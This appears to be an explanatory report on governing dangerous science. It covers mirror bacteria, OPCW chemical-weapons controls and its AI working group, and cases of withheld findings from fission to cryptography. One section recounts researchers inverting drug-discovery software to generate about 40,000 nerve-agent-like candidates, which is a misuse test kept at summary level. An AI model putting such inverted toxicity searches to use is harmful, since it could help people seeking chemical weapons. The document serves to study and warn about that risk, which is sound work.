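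Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that mirror bacteria would get in the same way and might then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outdoors, they would be safe from phages, the viruses that kill many bacteria, and perhaps from the microbes that eat bacteria.

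### From research goal to warning

Chemists saw the problem early. A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" and that anyone planning to make it should first consider this in detail (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). Few people considered it, because mirror cells seemed too remote to worry about.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. One of their favourite ideas was to make a mirror bacterium, which might help explain the origin of life and produce long-lasting drugs. The foundation then made two grants for work towards mirror cells, one to the University of California, San Diego and one to Yale. The grants totalled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).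 Public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells, attended the 2019 workshop. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. The biologists did not know how large a mirror molecule chemists could now make, and the chemists did not know how far biologists had got with building cells from scratch.

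That same year Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity. Someone on its staff had suggested looking into mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed but knew that he was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner near Washington, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping that they would. Each found something new in the argument, but none could dismiss it.

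Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a larger group. Through late 2023 and early 2024 they presented specialists with the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat, and asked them to refute it. Several people changed their minds:

- Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared in one of the 2019 grants, became convinced of the danger and was embarrassed not to have seen it first. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, name Michael Kay of the University of Utah as another grant recipient who turned against the goal.
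- Glass thought at first that the danger could not be real. He changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, took him through the arguments on both sides.
- Timothy Hand, an immunologist, began by reasoning that the body can make antibodies against any shape. When he looked more closely, he saw that the trouble would start earlier, because immune cells might not notice the invader at all.

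These conversions are better evidence than a petition would be, because Adamala, Kay and Glass had professional reasons to want the opposite answer. But people who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the resulting article, so its author list doesn't show how many people disagreed.

### What the group knew and what it inferred

The article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors came from ten countries and worked in synthetic biology, immunology, plant and animal physiology, microbial ecology, evolution, biosecurity and the detection of life on other planets. Most had initially been sceptical. Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders.

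Nobody could test a mirror bacterium, so the group reasoned from experiments on mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria. Some of its main claims rest on this evidence more directly than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The body struggles to cut up mirror proteins, which do not reliably provoke antibodies | Experiments on mirror proteins |
| Some mirror bacteria could grow on food that has no handedness | Experiments on ordinary bacteria such as *E. coli*, whose mirror versions should do the same |
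| Ordinary phages could not infect them | Inference from well-understood chemistry |
| Immune systems would largely fail against a whole mirror bacterium | Inference from single molecules to an organism |
| Infections could kill people, animals and plants | Inference from the immune failure above |
| The bacteria could spread through many ecosystems | A scenario that the group "cannot rule out" |

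Szostak made a similar distinction in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He was "absolutely 100 percent sure" about the phages, but only predicted that mirror bacteria would escape all or almost all immune surveillance.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from molecules to whole organisms. A bacterium presents the immune system with many kinds of molecule at once, and recognising a few might be enough to detect it. Critics point to glycans, sugar chains on the surface of cells, which occur in nature in both left- and right-handed forms, both of which the immune system can recognise. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reported that early computer simulations suggested few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immune evasion was less certain.

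Some of this uncertainty could be reduced safely. Researchers could expose immune cells to more mirror molecules, or put ordinary bacteria into an artificial mirror environment, which by symmetry is equivalent to putting mirror bacteria into an ordinary one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed low-risk experiments. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, told Ireland that the immune question should not be hard to check, given a laboratory and funding.

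The case for restraint could hold even if some claims in the table were wrong. Adamala and colleagues argued that the possible harm was irreversible and that the benefits were small, because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell. If that is right, even a modest chance of disaster is reason enough not to proceed. They also considered safeguards, such as making the bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. The bacterium might evolve to live without the nutrient, or escape through human error. Even if neither happened, someone intending misuse could remove the safeguard fairly easily, or copy the published method without it.

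"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts to do so. It aimed to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. It proposed no new limits on mirror drugs or on most research into synthetic cells.

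### Meetings, refusals and a funding ban

In 2025, participants at a conference in Asilomar, held 50 years after the original one, signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. In June, the Institut Pasteur in Paris held a public symposium, followed by a day of workshops for nearly 100 scientists, ethicists, officials and funders. They concluded that mirror organisms should not be created and that funders could help by refusing to support such work. A conference in Manchester in September discussed technologies that might lead to a mirror cell, and the National University of Singapore planned another event for autumn 2026.

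The German Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders said they would not fund research towards mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

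The US National Academies held a workshop with 26 presentations on 29 and 30 September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record much less agreement than the Paris meeting reached. Speakers said that significant evidence about the threat was lacking, and asked how the immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors and whether natural predators could eat them. One speaker thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. These are individual speakers' views, since the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

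RAND, an American research organisation, took the scientists' warning as its premise and considered what a government should do in response, so its report adds little new evidence of danger. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advised the United States to commit clearly to not making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. They wanted early cooperation with China and open research, because they thought secrecy would be impossible to maintain and likely to start a race. They also warned against waiting for signs of progress, since there may be few reliable ones before the first organism exists. That is a problem for those at the National Academies workshop who hoped to set technical milestones at which researchers would stop and reassess.

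The July 2026 US ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also covers mirror organisms. In February, Ireland had found no sign that the major scientific bodies had adopted a formal moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment has since convened an international group to recommend policies. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese research institute, according to the Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

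### The case against

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues agree that this would be a handicap but reply that food without handedness is common, including inside possible hosts, and that engineers could equip the bacteria to eat ordinary glucose. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or stable outside tightly controlled conditions.

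Others worry more about the effect on useful research. Drugs containing mirror amino acids are already on sale, and they last longer in the body because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to speed up their production with a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. In 2022 he made key parts of a simplified one. Before the Manchester meeting, Peplow (2025) reported in *How should 'mirror life' research be restricted?* that Zhu said he had never wanted to make a mirror cell and was still many years from a working mirror ribosome.

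Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between the ribosome and a cell. Ellington doubts the danger, yet he suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. They disagree partly about how hard it is to get from a ribosome to a cell, and further work on ordinary synthetic cells should help to settle that question.

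### Why agreement came easily, up to a point

The working group estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) repeated that range in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service, summarising the technical report, wrote that making them within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. It added that AI design tools might lower the technical hurdles, which is a reason not to count on having 30 years.

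Few laboratories aimed to create mirror life, and leading members of the field were among those who gave up that goal. No company had a product to lose. The known grants were small, and researchers could use their skills on neighbouring topics. A mirror weapon would also threaten the country that released it. The Carnegie Endowment sees mirror life's lack of substantial benefits as part of a rare opportunity for prevention.

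The dispute over the ribosome supports this explanation. Biologists broadly agreed about the organism, which hardly anyone needed, but disagreed about the ribosome, which might help to make medicines. The fact that mirror life was still a long way off also had a drawback. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consulted thought it was too early for regulation, and she wanted them to say what would show that the time had come.

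### Who paid

Philanthropy paid for much of the early work and the later discussions. Open Philanthropy funded Esvelt, and it employed Wagstaff when he visited Glass. Some of the authors then set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that organises discussions of the risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation. The Sloan grant was for a series of scientist-led dialogues, according to the foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the fund. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no money for their part in the research.

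The fund organised the Paris conference with the Institut Pasteur, sponsored the National Academies workshop and provides the secretariat for Carnegie's policy group. With a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, it also supported a meeting of more than 125 people, described in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Open Philanthropy separately recommended $250,000 for fellowships to attend the 2025 Asilomar conference, which covered biotechnology as a whole.

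The participants overlapped as well. The Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore each employed one of the 38 authors. Two more co-chair the Carnegie group, and another, Matthew Nicotra, helped write both RAND reports. Such overlap is understandable in a small field, and sceptics could make their case at the National Academies workshop even though the fund had paid for it. But the meetings and reports amount to far fewer independent checks than their number suggests. That makes the German committee's review more valuable, and new experiments on immune recognition would be more valuable still.

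## How do chemists watch for new chemical weapons?

Chemists have a permanent organisation to watch for new weapons, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror life had to find their own experts and money. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to chemical plants and takes advice on new science that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1993, came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states.

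### A ban based on purpose

Chemists invent new compounds all the time, so a treaty that banned only named poisons would soon be out of date. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or testing gas masks, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW explains that it applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical.

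Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but using it to attack people in the Syrian civil war broke the treaty. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

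The general purpose criterion would cover a poison somebody invents tomorrow. But inspectors cannot see what a factory owner intends, and a tank of chlorine looks the same whatever it is for. The treaty therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments declare and where inspectors look.

| Category | What it contains | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents | Small amounts only, for research, medicine and protection, under the strictest declaration and inspection rules |
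| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients but that industry makes in bulk | Declarations and inspections above larger amounts |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declarations from larger plants, some of which inspectors visit |

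The last row covers plants that make nothing on the lists but have equipment that could make more dangerous chemicals. Inspectors can visit these too. In 2024 the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections, and it has now carried out 500 in China, the country with the largest chemical industry, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Several thousand sites worldwide are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit.

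The system works best on weapons that governments declare. By 2022, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Syria is the main counterexample. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how the Syrian government continued to use chemical weapons.

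### How the Novichoks came to be listed

The Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

No Novichok was on the schedules at the time, but Chemistry World pointed out that the attack still broke the treaty because of the general purpose criterion. For the same reason, a government that held Novichoks as weapons had to declare them. But the routine declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover Novichoks, so the OPCW had no right to monitor small amounts that a government kept for permitted purposes, such as research. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told the magazine that countries may hold small quantities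 of Schedule 1 chemicals but inspectors track these "down to milligram quantities".

Amending the treaty is slow, but technical changes to its schedules can follow a quicker procedure. A proposal passes if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and no member state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full conference of members decides. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first and proposed other chemicals. It changed its position after the other members accepted its list, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

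The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty came into force. Chemistry World counted five new families of chemicals, while the OPCW counts four new entries. Costanzi Research gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, which was 180 days after the OPCW formally notified its members and 27 months after the attack.

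That is fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members, two of which were accusing each other over the crime, but much slower if counted from the invention of the Novichoks some four decades earlier. A former Soviet chemist had already described them in public. The OPCW's scientific advisers mentioned the name in their report for the treaty's 2013 review, but said they had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed.

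Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet. The schedules are public, so a new entry creates an information hazard by revealing which chemicals experts fear. Listing whole families helps a little, because a chemist cannot escape the controls by changing one small part of a molecule, but it also gives readers a broader hint. Listing is easy to justify when somebody has already used the chemical in an assassination, because it is already publicly known. If only a few specialists know about a chemical, it may be better to rely on the general purpose criterion and say nothing.

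### The Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to review scientific developments and to have the OPCW's director-general set up a scientific advisory board. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for reviews but has no such board. Brackmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that none of the many proposals for a regular review process had won consensus, so the work was left to governments that volunteered.

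The OPCW's board has 25 members. The director-general chooses them from people whom governments nominate, but they serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their countries. Membership changes gradually, and four new members joined at the April 2025 session (OPCW, 2025). Before each five-yearly review of the treaty, the board writes a long report on developments in science and technology. When a subject needs more time or other expertise, the board can recommend a temporary working group, which brings in outsiders for a fixed period. Earlier groups covered subjects including verification, biotoxins and education.

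The working group on AI is an example. The board had been following related technology since at least 2012, when it noted the growth of chemical databases, and in June 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. At its May 2024 session it recommended a working group, and the director-general agreed in a formal response to the board's report (OPCW, 2024). The group's term ran from January to December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included board members, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries.

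The group met in person three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and online every two weeks for most of the year. It heard 26 presentations, including three from OPCW staff who explained what inspectors need. Four subgroups drafted findings, which the whole group had to approve by consensus. The full board received a summary of each meeting, such as OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), prepared for the board's session in May 2026.

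The final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March with 16 non-binding recommendations. In the presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), the board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, stress that the group gave scientific advice and left political decisions to the director-general and the member states.

### What the board's experts concluded about AI

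Making a nerve agent has always required hard-to-get ingredients and equipment, as well as tacit knowledge, such as how to fix a reaction that goes wrong or make a larger batch. The working group found that AI now helps with some of the planning. Software can suggest a series of reactions for making a molecule, which reduces the time and expertise needed.

The group was also concerned about two kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Both are mainly useful for legitimate research, and their digital records could make work easier to check. But a customer may never buy or handle any chemicals, so investigators who look for suspicious purchases might see only part of the activity.

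Much of this is a forecast. The group relied largely on reviews of legitimate research and on policy papers, which are good evidence of what the tools can do for a working chemist but weaker evidence of how much they would help someone with bad intentions and little training. The group wrote that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, and that combining them with planning software could "in principle" let a user make complex molecules remotely.

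Its recommendations on misuse are mostly about finding out more and talking to people. The OPCW should:

- keep monitoring AI, since no single assessment will stay current;
- maintain a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that let anyone in without checks;
- work with AI developers, chemists and journals to make them aware of the treaty;
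- develop a list of warning signs that would help governments recognise misuse.

The list of companies could be the most useful of these. A company that runs planning software on its own computers is a potential chokepoint, like a supplier of synthetic DNA, because it can check who its customers are, block requests for prohibited chemicals and notice odd patterns of use. However, some of the tools are open-source and run on the user's own machine, where nobody can check how they are used. The OPCW also cannot compel companies to carry out these checks. According to the report, it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and it can only persuade companies or help to write standards.

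Half of the 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. In the one that concerns new weapons, the group suggested using AI to map the chemicals that resemble known warfare agents, and to look for ways of making such agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Thousands of these similar chemicals may fall outside the current schedules. A map of them would let the OPCW prepare before an attack, which it failed to do with the Novichoks. The map would be dangerous if it leaked, so before making it, the OPCW would need to decide who may see it.

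The European Union and the United States helped pay for the working group. It is doubtful whether the OPCW can do all the monitoring the group recommends, because it would have to hire AI specialists while its finances look less secure. Koblentz reported in October 2026 that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

Inspectors visit factories, but most chemists work in places that are never inspected. In 2015, a group of chemists from more than 20 countries, brought together with the OPCW's help, wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines. The guidelines state that chemistry should benefit people and the environment, and that chemists should learn how others could misuse their work, protect chemicals and equipment from theft, and make sure that those they supervise do no harm. Nobody checks whether chemists follow the guidelines,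 and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

Such a code will not stop a chemist who has decided to make weapons. Fritz Haber, who won a Nobel Prize for the chemistry behind artificial fertiliser, led Germany's development of poison gas in the First World War. He knew he was making weapons and thought it was his duty.

Most chemists mean well, and Brackmann and colleagues, who organise meetings on the subject, found that researchers' lack of awareness was usually a bigger problem than their intentions. A code can help because teachers can use it in courses, professional societies can build on it, and employees can point to it when refusing a task. The guidelines were part of a wider effort that also produced a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. The OPCW's working group on AI cited research suggesting that codes work best when scientists, officials and security specialists keep talking to one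 another.

### Spiez Convergence

One place where chemists discuss the risk of new chemical weapons is Spiez, a Swiss town with a government laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2014 Switzerland started a conference series there called Spiez Convergence. The name refers to the growing overlap between chemistry and biology, as chemists make biological molecules and industry uses enzymes to make chemicals. The laboratory runs the series with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, with support from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. The conferences take place about every two years. According to Spiez Laboratory (2024), the sixth was held in September 2024 by invitation only, with a report to be published afterwards.

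The organisers look for research that could affect the chemical or biological weapons conventions and invite the people doing it. Speakers come from universities, start-ups and large companies, and the audience includes officials who work on arms control. The director-general of the OPCW opened the 2022 meeting. Brackmann and colleagues say that the invitation itself often has an effect, because speakers have to think before they arrive about what harm their work could do.

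Repeated meetings also let participants correct their mistakes. When 3D printing was new, some feared that it would let people make weapons equipment at home and get round export controls, but by 2022 it had not developed that way. Participants have also been able to set aside some other technologies, while DNA synthesis has come up repeatedly. This is the organisers' own account, and nobody seems to have measured how much the meetings change what researchers or governments do. In one case, though, the effect of an invitation is easy to trace.

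### A drug company tests its own software

In 2020 the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The small company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. Its scientists had spent years building software to predict whether molecules would be toxic, so that they could avoid the toxic ones. They had not considered that someone might use such software to find toxic molecules.

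As a test, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had the software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, search for ones similar to a known nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Some were existing chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that a number of these would be more toxic than the original nerve agent. Urbina said that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

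The two men did not narrow down the results, test any of the molecules or work out how to make them. They presented the work at Spiez in 2021 and wrote it up with Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. A scientific journal published their commentary in March 2022.

In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says that he and his co-authors had already left details out of their paper when the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove more. The journal then published the paper earlier than planned, which they discovered when they saw people discussing it online. Some readers wrote to ask for the molecules, but Ekins's company refused to share them.

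The team then briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lentzos hoped the research would be a "springboard for policy development". In August she and Ekins argued on a podcast that governments should deal more quickly with the misuse of such software (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*). It is hard to trace any particular rule to the briefing, but the experiment became a standard example, and the OPCW's working group on AI still cited it four years later.

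The Hague guidelines had existed for about five years when the invitation arrived. These were experienced scientists with good intentions who worked on toxicity every day, yet the general advice to consider misuse had evidently not reached them, or had made no impression. They considered it when they were specifically asked to give a talk about it. They later suggested that AI drug companies should agree to a code inspired by the guidelines, which might work if companies are also specifically asked to consider misuse.

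### Designing a molecule and making one

Several experts thought the alarm went too far. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would really help develop weapons.

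von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, made the case in more detail. Anyone in the field, he wrote, already knew that software built to avoid toxicity could be turned around. What it produces is a list of predictions. Many promising drugs fail because nobody can make them cheaply or because they do not behave in the body as expected, and there is no reason why poisons should be different. A usable weapon also has to meet requirements that have nothing to do with toxicity. And a person who wanted to kill people would have little need of a new nerve agent, since the old ones are quite lethal enough.

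Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, also argued that copying an old agent would be easier than developing a new one. Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, who worked on the experiment, accepted this as useful context and added that any of the new molecules would still be illegal as a weapon. Recent attacks fit Blum's argument. The attacks in Syria involved chlorine, among other chemicals, and the Salisbury attack involved an agent from an old state programme.

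Ekins had answered similar doubts soon after the commentary came out, before von Csefalvay and Blum published theirs. He called the work "incredibly preliminary", but thought commentators who asked why the team had not made any of the molecules were missing the point. The software had found known chemical weapons, and to him that was enough validation and a good place to stop. He was more worried about companies with fewer scruples. Investors and clients expect drug companies to make and test the molecules their AI proposes, so another firm might go on to make them.

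The critics were right about what the experiment had shown. It tested one step of a threat model, the choice of a molecule, which had probably never been the main obstacle. Finding known weapons among the results is good evidence that the software was searching in a dangerous area, but weak evidence that the new candidates would be toxic, and no evidence that anyone could make them.

Their argument has since weakened in one respect. Von Csefalvay conceded that a malicious group would be interested in an agent it could make without controlled ingredients, or one that detectors would miss, but said the models of the time did not help with that. By 2026 the OPCW's working group thought planning software might find ways to make such agents, and wanted the organisation to look for them first. The physical work is still difficult, and how long it stays so depends a good deal on who gets to use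 automated laboratories.

The paper proposed checking users' credentials before giving them access, limiting how many molecules a user could generate, and setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Von Csefalvay disagreed, arguing that a determined adversary would get round all of these measures, while honest researchers would have to put up with the rules. He may be right about a government with its own chemists. For a less capable group, a credentials check could still be a real obstacle, and it would be only a small burden on a legitimate drug company. That makes it easier to justify on the present evidence than a licensing system for the whole field.

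## When have scientists withheld dangerous findings?

Ekins's company decided largely on its own to withhold its list of toxic molecules. Other researchers have made similar decisions with more at stake, sometimes under pressure from governments, journals or rival laboratories.

Secrecy usually only delays the spread of a finding, because someone else can discover it later. The value of the delay depends on how long rediscovery takes and what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a locksmith finds that a common front-door lock opens with a bent hairpin. If the manufacturer can replace the locks within three months, and burglars are unlikely to work out the trick for a year, the locksmith should tell only the manufacturer. If nobody can replace the locks, silence only postpones the burglaries. If burglars will find the trick next week, silence mainly stops the owners from buying a bolt. Secrecy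 also prevents other people from checking the finding or using it to build a defence.

| Case | Who decided | What they held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Papers on uranium | Up to six years |
| Cryptography, from 1977 | Authors, with advice from US intelligence | Very little | No fixed period |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | A US advisory board, then the journals | Methods and genetic details | About six months |
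| Software flaws | The finder and the software's maker | Details of the flaw | Often up to 90 days |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | The researchers and a journal | Sensitive data and code | No fixed end |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Two AI companies, in consultation with the US government | Methods and the names of the algorithms | No announced end |

### Physicists and fission

In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, the reaction might spread and power a bomb. He had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing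 down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the worst.

By mid-March, their group had found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing. Szilard's friends then cabled a proposal for a pact to Frédéric Joliot's Paris laboratory, which had just published the same basic result. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to prove who was first, but journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed.

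Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team also risked losing credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research. An American news release had wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the main result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of 1945, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, and lists Fermi among those who pressed for secrecy. Weart's version is probably more reliable on both points because he worked from the private letters and cables.

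In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both countries started official research. Only a few laboratories could have done the experiment, but the pact could work only if all of them joined.

The war made physicists more willing to withhold findings. In early 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague also asked. The government declined to act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. That summer, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a review committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent the committee papers they were unsure about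 publishing, and its members advised whether to print them. Breit told editors he expected withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit.

The scheme was voluntary and, according to the official account, very successful. It was soon little used, because most physicists had left ordinary research for war work. Some papers stayed unpublished until 1946, when the army wanted to release whatever it safely could, according to APS News (2024).

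The clearest benefit came from withholding Fermi's measurement of carbon. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the silence was so valuable only because the Germans made a mistake. Their project had other troubles too. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that when the German armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

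When researchers suddenly stop publishing on a busy subject, their silence is also an information hazard, because it can reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. It is doubtful that the letter alone was decisive, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, since spies had already sent Moscow a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible. Still, Flerov was right, and he had reached his conclusion using only published journals.

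### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Physicists accepted censorship because of the war, but the cryptographers of the 1970s had no such reason to accept it, and many thought publishing would make people safer.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Until then, governments had done most of the advanced work on codes. In the United States this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified,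 though it accepted that the two men had used no classified material.

In July 1977, an engineer named Joseph Meyer warned the organisers of an upcoming symposium that papers on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal but advised Hellman to speak in place of his students, who would find a long court case harder to bear. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action.

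The government's legal position was weak. The patent office put secrecy orders on two privately developed encryption devices, then lifted both in 1978 after protests. A 1978 Justice Department memorandum concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

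The NSA therefore tried persuasion. At Inman's request, a study group of academics, university administrators and the agency's lawyer looked for a compromise. In 1981 it proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, where it could, its reasons. Authors could appeal to a panel of five or ignore the advice. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reported that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors.

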